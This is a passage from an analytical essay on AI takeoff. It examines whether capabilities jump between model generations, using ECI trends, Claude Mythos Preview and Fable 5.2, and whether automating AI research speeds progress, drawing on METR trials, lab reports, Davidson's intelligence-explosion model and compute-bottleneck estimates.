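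The wider economy may still be short of the 20% mark, which is about $10 trillion a year. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the revenue of the leading AI companies was growing 4.1-fold a year in late 2025. At that rate, it would have risen from about $20 billion then to about $80 billion now. Revenue understates AI's potential value, because customers gain more than they pay and many firms have barely started to use AI. Even so, that value would have to be about 125 times revenue to reach the mark.

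AI can enter the gap for research before it enters the gap for the economy as a whole, and Davidson expected this to happen.

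## Whether AI capabilities jump from one generation to the next

If AI can cross much of the effective compute gap in one jump, there might have been smaller jumps between past generations of models. After a jump, AI is more capable than the old trend implied, but it then improves at the old pace. If the trend steepens instead, the lead over the old trend keeps growing, even if no single model stands out. Adding a missing ingredient would cause a jump, while AI that speeds up AI research would first steepen the trend.

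### Emergent abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected many apparent jumps in what language models can do. They called an ability emergent if large models have it but small ones don't, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the small models' results. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than about 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on arithmetic problems such as adding three-digit numbers, but accuracy rose steeply from that size up.

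Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring created most of the apparent jumps in language models' abilities. In one large collection of tests, over 92% of the apparent emergent abilities occurred under two scoring rules that give no credit for nearly correct answers. When the researchers instead measured how far GPT-3's answers were from the correct digits, accuracy improved smoothly with model size.

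For example, suppose a task has ten steps and a model has the same chance of success at each one. The model passes only if it gets all ten right.

| Accuracy per step | Average number of steps right | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 8 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 9 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 59.9% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90.4% |

On a task that requires ten correct steps, an increase in accuracy per step from 50% to 70% raises the pass rate by less than three percentage points, while an increase from 70% to 90% raises it by 32. A model with 50% accuracy per step would usually score zero on a test with 100 such tasks, so the ability would seem to appear suddenly a few generations later.

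The same arithmetic applies to longer tasks. A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row, and one with 99.9% accuracy has an even chance of completing 693. Cutting the error rate tenfold therefore lets the model complete tasks about ten times as long. If the error rate falls by a steady percentage each year, the time horizon grows exponentially.

This explains away most of the early evidence for jumps in underlying skill. The jumps in results still matter, because a lot of real work is all-or-nothing too. A payroll system that gets nine of its ten steps right still pays people the wrong amount. But anyone who tracks the accuracy of each step can see the improvement coming.

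### A faster trend since 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) partly avoids this problem because its tests vary in difficulty. In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted one line to the scores of ten record-setting models without reasoning, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It fitted another to the scores of 13 record-setting reasoning models, from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The first line rises by about 6 points a year and the second by about 14.

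In September 2024, the line for reasoning models was also higher, at 137.3 compared with 132.6 for the other line. That 4.7-point jump equaled about nine months of progress at the old pace. By June 2026, the reasoning line was 18 points above an extension of the old one, and roughly three-quarters of that lead came from the steeper slope. Reasoning models therefore brought a small jump in level and a large change in slope, much like the historical cases in which Grace found that a discontinuity came with a lasting change of pace.

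Since then, progress has been steady. All 13 reasoning models were within about two points of the trend line, which is less than two months of progress.

AI progress may not follow a straight line. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and checked how well each predicted later models. Two separate lines did best overall on three of the four measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests), but several curves that get steeper over time also did well. The data therefore don't establish whether progress changed pace once in 2024 or has been speeding up continuously, and the two possibilities give very different forecasts for the next few years.

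The fourth measure, based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. The benchmark gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers haven't trained models for such conditions. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a real change. The three measures that accelerated consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily use reinforcement learning. Abilities that are harder to check may not have improved as quickly.

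It also isn't certain that reasoning caused the change. Over the same few months, developers used more reinforcement learning and let models use more compute for each answer. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, dated the change on the ECI to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out.

Time horizons show a similar change. METR originally estimated that they doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post, the estimate rose to about tenfold a year, a doubling in a little under four months, after METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. Some of the revision comes from the change in tasks, but METR had already noted a possible doubling time of three to five months for 2024, based on only six models.

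The ECI leads to a consistent estimate. If five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, a gain of 14 points a year means the horizon doubles about every four months. The LessWrong post predicts that the pace will fall back in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. ECI scores from late 2026 show no sign of this yet.

### Claude Mythos Preview

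Claude Mythos Preview is the best-known candidate for a jump between generations. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 and, because of its hacking ability, gave access only to selected partners, who used it to find weaknesses in their own software. Anthropic tracks its models with its own version of the ECI, which uses different benchmarks. The company fitted a line to the scores of eight earlier models, ending with Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and got a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line, which is about five months of progress at that rate.

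Mythos Preview was much less exceptional when compared with the whole industry. *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis from about a month after the announcement, used published test results to estimate the model's score on the ordinary ECI. The estimates ranged from 160.4 to 161.5, depending on the benchmarks used, which put the model one to two months ahead of the trend. The uncertainty range for the lower estimate ran from one month behind the trend to almost four months ahead.

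Even this small lead may come partly from the choice of dates. The analysis dated other models from their general release but Mythos Preview from its announcement, when the public couldn't use it. Companies often test models privately for weeks before release, so the other models probably existed earlier than their dates suggest.

Individual benchmarks can also be misleading. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing bugs in real software, Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, ten months ahead of the trend. But OpenAI had found that at least 16.4% of the problems were faulty, so a model that had not seen the solutions would be unlikely to score above 83.6%. Memorised answers may account for part of the result. On SWE-bench Pro, which has different problems and was meant to prevent memorisation, the model was about three months ahead.

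### The jump in hacking ability

Estimates of the jump in cybersecurity differ more. *How good is Mythos?* pooled the available tests and put Mythos Preview 0.75 months ahead of the trend, slightly less than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 benchmarks into a cybersecurity index, which put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead.

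The later estimate is probably better. Some of the first tests used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview that was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5. The version partners received in April was much stronger. Several early tests were also too easy to separate the best models. Harder tests came out later, including some that require a model to turn a known weakness into a working attack.

One of the most striking results partly reflects all-or-nothing scoring. The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take an expert over ten hours in total. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. But Opus 4.6 had already completed 28 steps in its best attempt, so the rise from no completions to three in ten exaggerates the gain in skill.

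Mythos Preview's effect on the world did look abrupt. Across 21 organisations, publicly recorded serious software vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. This fits Yudkowsky's argument that smooth progress can have abrupt effects. But Anthropic was also offering its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, and earlier models might have found many of the same vulnerabilities with that much spending. In curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability. The maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding vulnerabilities than the AI tools they had already used.

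### Why Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's trend

In spring 2026, Todd considered several explanations for the apparent acceleration in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* It could be a fluke, or Anthropic could have been catching up with its rivals or done an unusually large training run. If AI had instead learned general skills for long tasks, or was making Anthropic's researchers far more productive, the faster progress should continue.

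A good part of the jump came from Anthropic catching up with the rest of the industry. Opus 4.6 scored 155 on the ordinary ECI, about two points below Epoch AI's trend for the industry, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6 a month later. A move from behind the industry to slightly ahead of it would look large on a chart of Anthropic's models but small on a chart of every company's models. Sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro reached 161.7, about the same as the estimates for Mythos Preview.

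A larger training run could explain the rest, and perhaps the whole jump. At about 13 ECI points per order of magnitude of effective compute, 5.8 extra points require nearly three times as much effective compute as the trend would have provided. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's previous models, so Todd infers that it was about five times as large. Training a model that large would have used enough extra compute even without more training data. If a larger run did cause the jump, Anthropic had brought future progress forward, and could keep up the faster pace only by continuing to increase compute just as quickly.

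Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 scored only one point above the old trend, within the margin of error. It belongs to a smaller class of model, so its score fits the explanation that Mythos Preview did better because it was larger. The score is weaker evidence against an acceleration in research, because nine days left little time for Mythos Preview to help improve another model, although Anthropic's staff probably had it earlier.

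Todd thought the most plausible explanations for the jump were a fluke, catching up or a larger training run, and doubted that AI had made researchers productive enough to cause it. Anthropic also attributed the jump to human research. One model wasn't enough evidence to settle the question. Anthropic's estimate of how much its progress had sped up depended on when it assumed the pace had changed. The new slope was 1.9 times the old one if the change came with Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times if it came with Opus 4.6, about two months later.

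Time horizon measurements couldn't show whether capabilities had jumped either. Todd estimated from Anthropic's index that Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of about 40 hours, but the longest task in METR's collection at the time was 30 hours.

### The models that followed

Todd suggested watching whether the next one or two major models were also above the trend on the ECI. The table compares several models with Epoch AI's line for reasoning models. The fit ends in June 2026, so the later trend values are extrapolations.

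| Model | Release date in 2026 | ECI score | Trend on that date | Distance from trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | 155.0 | 157.1 | 2 months behind |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April (announced) | about 161 (estimate) | 159.5 | 1 month ahead |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 155.9 | 159.9 | 3 months behind |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 161.7 | 160.1 | 1 month ahead |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | 162.0 | on trend |
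| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 161.1 | 163.1 | 2 months behind |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 161.6 | 163.7 | 2 months behind |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 174 | 167.9 | 5 months ahead |

By August, Mythos Preview looked like a one-time jump. No model had beaten Fable 5's score for two months, and the record had fallen about two points behind the trend. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, was only modestly better than Mythos Preview at cybersecurity. We would expect a gain that small after a jump in level, but also from two months of ordinary progress.

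The autumn models caught up with the trend and then passed it. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics part of the index but scored 164 on software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. The overall score can therefore hide a jump in one field if progress in another is slower. Google's Gemini 4 Argon also scored 166 in October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

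Then Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, point out that this was above the trend for reasoning models but is "just one data point". The score was six points above the trend line, nearly three times as far as any of the 13 models used to fit it. It was right at the upper end of the 90% range that Epoch AI's method gives for that date, so chance alone would produce a score this high about one time in 20.

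ECI scores also change after publication. By November, GPT-6 Astra's score had risen from 166 to 169, equivalent to about ten weeks of progress. Epoch AI had also changed its statistical method, but that moved strong models' scores by only about one point on average. A downward revision of similar size to Fable 5.2's score could remove much of its lead over the trend.

### Evidence for a steeper slope

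METR's investigation of Anthropic gives another reason to take the autumn scores seriously. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Because the estimate covers a year of models, it is better evidence of a change in slope than Mythos Preview was.

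The estimate still depends on how the researchers analyse the data. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable choices give 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR considers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or Anthropic's models may be less specialised for benchmarks than its rivals' models.

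We can do a rough check with Epoch AI's public scores, by comparing record-setting models at the start and end of each period:

| | February 2024 to autumn 2025 | Autumn 2025 to November 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | 12.9 points a year | 24.4 points a year | 1.9 |
| All developers' models | 14.8 points a year | 21.7 points a year | 1.5 |

Both ratios are close to METR's, but they depend heavily on Fable 5.2. If we end the second period in mid-August instead, the industry's rate is 14.4 points a year, and there is no acceleration. The next few models will show whether the slope has changed.

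METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration at Anthropic. That counts against larger training runs as an explanation for the whole year, though a larger run could still account for Mythos Preview's lead in April. METR also thinks causes other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025 than they do now. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

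### How large the jumps are

None of these jumps comes close to the ten years of progress that Davidson and AI Impacts require for a discontinuity.

| Event | Lead over the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| First reasoning models | 9 months |
| Mythos Preview, on Anthropic's index | 5 months |
| Mythos Preview, in cybersecurity | 7 months (3 to 13) |
| Fable 5.2 | 5 months |

At 14 points a year, a ten-year jump would be 140 ECI points, seven times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A defender of the threshold view could object that requiring a ten-year jump is too strict for a field that moves so quickly. Five months of progress in 2026 is a lot, and ten years at that pace could take AI past human level without any jump.

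It may be fairer to compare the jumps with the effective compute gap. If the gap is four orders of magnitude, or about 50 ECI points, Fable 5.2's lead of six points covers an eighth of it. No model has yet jumped most of the way from limited systems to full automation. If the gap is only one order of magnitude, the same lead covers almost half of it, and a jump of a size already seen could make takeoff much shorter.

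Reasoning is the closest thing in this record to a missing ingredient. It improved results on many tests at once and changed the pace of progress, as expected under the threshold view. But the first reasoning models scored only a few points higher than their predecessors, and the next 25 points took 21 months and a dozen more record-setting models. Developers found reasoning in a weak form and improved it step by step, which is how Christiano expects such discoveries to happen.

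The record can't rule out a larger jump later, because Yudkowsky and Soares expect little warning before the threshold. It also covers almost only public models. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally before announcing it, and a company that kept its best models private for longer could be further ahead than the public trend suggests. An outsider might then see several months of steady internal progress as one jump.

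A lasting increase in the rate of progress would shorten takeoff more than any jump so far. At 14 points a year, AI would cross a 50-point gap in about three and a half years, and a single six-point jump would shorten that by five months. If progress continued at the past year's rate of 21.7 points a year, AI would cross the gap in about two years and four months, more than a year sooner, without any further jumps.

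## Whether automating AI research speeds it up

Davidson's growth model predicts that AI will speed up AI research well before it can do all of the research itself. If this is right, the speedup should already be visible at companies where AI does much of the work. People who stress bottlenecks expect a far smaller speedup, because the slowest parts of research, such as waiting for an experiment to finish, would still limit the pace.

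### Trials with programmers

The first careful trial found that AI slowed programmers down. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers for METR to list real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years, then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of the 246 tasks. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had expected AI to shorten them by 24%, and afterwards still believed it had shortened them by 20%.

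AI had less to contribute because these were large, mature projects that the programmers knew very well. The AI tools were also from the first half of 2025. Becker and colleagues warn against concluding that AI is useless in other settings or that later models would fail in this one. Their more lasting finding is that people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them.

METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. AI shortened tasks by 18% for the ten programmers who had taken part before, with a confidence interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer. It shortened tasks by 4% for the 47 new programmers, with an interval from 15% shorter to 9% longer. These figures correspond to working 1.22 and 1.04 times as fast, but both confidence intervals include no effect.

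The true gain was probably larger, because by then many programmers refused to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for three of them but saves only 4% on the others. If the programmer keeps those three out of the trial, the measured saving is 4%, but the saving across all ten is 18%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to accept working without AI.

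A participant in the original trial described the same habit in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, so the 2025 result may also have been somewhat too pessimistic. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates how much the missing tasks and people could matter. Under assumptions chosen to favour AI, the overall speed-up rises from 6% to about 20%, which is still far below the gains that people at AI companies report.

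### Self-reports and lines of code

Surveys give higher estimates than trials. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI helped them. The median answers were that they worked three times as fast with AI, but that the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as high, depending on the wording of the question. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for tasks that weren't worth doing before. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may barely help the project.

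Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could check the public work of two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the survey may also have attracted unusually keen users.

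Estimates from Anthropic staff are higher still. In March 2026 the company polled 130 members of its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this plausible but says the true figure is probably somewhat lower. Todd reports that Ryan Greenblatt put it at about 1.6 times. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic staff for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and considered the results weak evidence about risk.

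Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude had written more than 80% of it. Code is easier to count than research, but the extra lines may be padding or serve projects of little value. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Kwa (2026) argues the figure still implies that researchers get more than twice as much done. Suppose they used to spend half their time coding and half on other work, and every project needs both in fixed proportions. Even if coding became instantaneous, they could finish only twice as many projects, and so would write only twice as much code. Eight times as much code therefore means that coding used to take much more of their time, or that extra code can partly replace other work. All the economic models Kwa tried gave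 a gain of more than twofold.

The argument assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. A commenter on Kwa's post points to the same weakness, saying the calculation works only if little of the new code is wasted. People have less reason to avoid waste when code costs almost nothing. Kwa says others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

### Research judgement

Once AI can write the code, progress depends more on deciding what to try. Anthropic tested how well models make these decisions, using 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour. Models saw the session up to that point and suggested a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's choice in 51% of the comparisons and Mythos Preview's in 64%.

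The test favoured the models because the researchers had made poor choices in all 129 cases. When Anthropic ran the same comparison on 127 cases where the researcher's next move was strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. At these rates, a model like Mythos Preview would match researchers overall only if about two-thirds of the researchers' decisions were as poor as those in the main test. The improvement from one model to the next is more informative than the 64% result.

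AI does much better when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had made the same starting code about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so real training runs would gain far less.

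Results for whole research projects are mixed. In one Anthropic experiment, AI agents looked for better ways to supervise a strong model with a weaker one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether agents could invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the published technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

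### Why faster coding adds less to overall progress

If AI makes coding four times as fast, a ten-hour project that included four hours of coding now takes seven hours, one for coding and six for everything else. A researcher can therefore complete 1.43 times as many projects in the same time. Even if coding were instantaneous, this would rise to only 1.67. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

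Research also needs chips for experiments. If labour and computing power contribute equally, software progress scales with the square root of labour, so it speeds up to about 1.2 times its old pace. With compute growing fivefold a year and software efficiency threefold, software supplies about 41% of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude, and faster coding doesn't speed up the 59% that comes from compute.

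| What gets faster | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Assumed | 4x |
| All of a researcher's work | 10 hours ÷ 7 hours | 1.43x |
| Software progress | √1.43 | 1.20x |
| Growth in effective compute | 0.59 + 0.41 × 1.20 | 1.08x |

A fourfold gain in coding therefore lets the company make a year's progress in about eleven months. If AI made researchers four times as productive at everything, the same calculation implies that progress would be 1.4 times as fast. Todd reports a similar estimate from Anthropic itself, that a fourfold gain in productivity would less than double the pace of progress. Todd converts Greenblatt's 1.6x into an overall gain of about 1.2x.

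The result depends heavily on the square root, which is an exponent of 0.5. If extra labour could fully make up for a shortage of chips, software progress would be the full 1.43 times as fast. With Kwa's middle value for the effect of labour, an exponent of 0.2, it would be only 7% faster.

Bottlenecks can also move. Anthropic found that its engineers now produce code faster than people can review it, and that staff have far more ideas than the company can pursue. An automated reviewer already checks every change, and Anthropic says it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. If AI takes over reviewing too, the gain from faster coding will grow even if coding itself doesn't improve.

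### Two companies, two answers

METR's investigation of Anthropic is the strongest evidence that AI has already sped up AI progress by a lot. Over 11 weeks, METR studied performance data, computing budgets and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz adds that it saw no strongly diminishing returns. But much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems.

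The finding is hard to reconcile with the calculation above. If AI alone made Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast, and chips accounted for the usual share of progress, software progress must have been about 2.7 times as fast. If software progress grows with the square root of labour, that would require more than seven times as much labour, well above the fourfold gain that staff reported in March. AI may have become much more helpful by October, the shortage of chips may matter less than the square root implies, or the 1.7x estimate may be too high.

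By contrast, Google DeepMind's safety report from the same autumn, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI is automating some parts of the work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment.

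AI writes most new code at Google too. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI's share rose from 25% in October 2024 to 75%. The Chinese outlet Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) reports that AI was making 91.3% of code changes at Google DeepMind by September, but that only 11.9% of the changes engineers merged had needed fewer than three rounds of human instructions. In the other 88.1%, people set the direction, corrected the AI or rewrote important parts.

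If AI automated 11.9% of tasks and didn't help with the others, Davidson's formula would imply a 1.14x gain in research output, which would be hard to notice. The real gain should be larger, since steering an AI usually takes less time than writing the code. Even so, a company can hand over nearly all its coding to AI and still see little change in the pace of its research.

In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. By this he means AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His claim may be consistent with the October report. As ideas get harder to find, AI could supply much of the extra effort a lab needs just to maintain its pace.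 The lab may also have sped up since September. But the chief of an AI company has reasons to emphasise such progress, while the October report is based on measurements.

The gap between the companies may also be smaller than it looks. When METR includes other developers' models, progress is only 1.4 times as fast as before. If AI caused 80% of that smaller acceleration, it alone made progress about 1.3 times as fast.

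### When AI does all the research

Partial automation speeds up AI research, while full automation also creates a loop, because better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which then improve the software further. A software intelligence explosion is a period in which this loop keeps accelerating AI progress without more chips.

Whether progress accelerates depends on *r*, which measures returns to research in Davidson's growth model. Each time researchers double their total effort to date, software efficiency doubles *r* times.

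Suppose an automated lab has accumulated 100 units of research effort and adds 100 units a year at its current efficiency. Its number of chips is fixed, and its yearly effort rises in proportion to software efficiency. Doubling its total effort takes 100 more units the first time, then 200, then 400. The table shows how long each doubling takes.

| | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
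| From 100 units to 200 | 9.9 months | 8.3 months | 6 months |
| From 200 to 400 | 14.1 months | 8.3 months | 3 months |
| From 400 to 800 | 19.9 months | 8.3 months | 1.5 months |
| Gain in software efficiency | 2.8x | 8x | 64x |

Each doubling needs twice as much work as the one before. If *r* is above 1, the AI workforce more than doubles each time, so the next doubling takes less time. If *r* is below 1, the workforce less than doubles, so progress slows but never stops. If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. The AI Futures Model applies the same test to research taste, and the multiplier in Yudkowsky's chain reaction has the same threshold.

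In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) estimate that *r* will be between 0.4 and 3.6 when AI first automates all AI research, with a central value of 1.2. They expect full automation to initially make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast. They also assume that *r* falls as software approaches its physical limits, which they place 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (OOMs) above the software of that time.

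An example with an initial eightfold speed-up, in the middle of their range, shows how much the value of *r* matters. Software efficiency that triples every year doubles in about seven and a half months, so at eight times the speed, the first doubling after full automation takes about four weeks. If *r* stays at 1.2, five doublings take just under four months. At 3.6, they take a little over two months. At 0.4, the initial speed-up is just as large but progress then slows, so five doublings take nearly eight years, and the fifth alone takes five years.

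Davidson and Houlden put the chance at about 60% that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and at about 20% for more than ten years. At fifteenfold annual growth in effective compute, three years of progress is 3.5 OOMs, nearly as much as Davidson's whole gap. They acknowledge that these probabilities rest on a good deal of guesswork. The central value of 1.2 is also so close to 1 that a modest error could mean progress fades instead of accelerating.

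### The compute bottleneck

Their calculation assumes that adding AI researchers will keep speeding up progress, even with the same chips. Critics reply that the researchers would have to share those chips for their experiments, and that progress would slow as ideas got harder to find and each discovery took more experiments.

In Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Davidson examines this objection with a formula that economists use for factories. If *L* is research labour and *C* is compute, both relative to today, and the two matter equally at first, the pace of software progress is

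(½*L*^*ρ* + ½*C*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

As in Davidson's growth model, *ρ* measures how well plenty of one thing makes up for a shortage of another. If it is negative, there is a maximum speed that no amount of labour can exceed. With compute held constant, the formula gives these speeds, as multiples of today's:

| Labour compared with today | *ρ* = −0.4 | *ρ* = −0.2 | *ρ* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
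| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000 times | 5.5 | 20 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | No maximum |

Epoch AI used a figure for American manufacturing that corresponds to a *ρ* of about −0.4. At that value, even unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress less than sixfold. Epoch AI concluded that an explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold, though it said nobody had a good estimate of *ρ* for AI research.

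Davidson thinks factories are a poor guide to AI research. Studies of factories usually cover cases where the ratio of labour to equipment changes by about a factor of two, whereas automation could multiply research labour by thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every employee at their company were as good as the best one. That speed-up, from human levels of talent alone, would exceed the maximum possible with a *ρ* of −0.4.

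Given time, people also reorganise their work around whatever is plentiful. If a factory suddenly gets twice as many workers, they get in each other's way, but the factory can later rebuild its production line to use them. Estimates over longer periods therefore find weaker bottlenecks. AI researchers that think very quickly might reorganise a lab in days or weeks. They could stop unpromising experiments early, learn more from small ones, or improve the tools around a model without retraining it.

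Davidson therefore expects *ρ* to lie between −0.2 and 0, and says that the difference matters little until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. The table suggests that it matters sooner, because with a thousand times today's labour, progress is already three times as fast with *ρ* at 0 as with *ρ* at −0.2.

### Chips or experiments?

The debate is largely about what is scarce. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. A software explosion would then increase the supply of experiments as well as researchers, which would ease the bottleneck on experiments without more chips.

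Critics can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative. If each such experiment uses 1% of the compute of the largest run, a company whose total compute and largest run both grow 100-fold can run no more of them than before. This limit matters more if the benefits of the best algorithms appear only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues' tests suggest. Davidson responds that algorithms have kept improving over the past decade, even though labs have probably run fewer near-frontier experiments.

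In *Estimating the Substitutability between Compute and Cognitive Labor in AI Research*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to settle the matter with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how much the companies changed their mix of compute and staff as compute became cheaper relative to wages. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour and companies use 2% more of it per researcher, the elasticity is 2. If the elasticity is below 1, *ρ* is negative and a fixed supply of compute limits the speed of research, however much labour is added. Above 1, *ρ* is positive and there is no such limit.

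Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor of about 2.6 when they counted raw compute, which implies that automated researchers could readily make up for a shortage of chips. The estimate fell to about zero when they counted near-frontier experiments instead, in which case automated researchers could hardly make up for the shortage at all.

The same history can give both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company uses 100 times as much of it per researcher. A tenfold change in price has produced a hundredfold change in use, so the elasticity is 2. Now suppose the company's largest training run has also grown 100-fold. Each near-frontier experiment uses 100 times as much compute and therefore costs ten times as much relative to wages, but the company still runs the same number per researcher. The price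 of an experiment has changed tenfold and the number run per researcher has not changed, so the elasticity is zero.

More data of the same kind would not decide between the two, because they differ over which experiments researchers learn from. The sample is also small, at four companies, and the method assumes that each company spends efficiently. A commenter on Davidson's post suspects that AI companies have spent too little on staff for historical and cultural reasons. If so, their spending is weaker evidence of how well labour can replace compute.

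Greenblatt uses a longer stretch of history to argue against a tight bottleneck. The compute available for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while the labour at the frontier has grown by three or four at most. If the two were poor substitutes, labour should have become the bottleneck long ago, and extra chips should have stopped helping. Davidson finds this convincing if the proposed bottleneck is raw compute, but less so if it is the number of near-frontier experiments, which has not grown in the same way.

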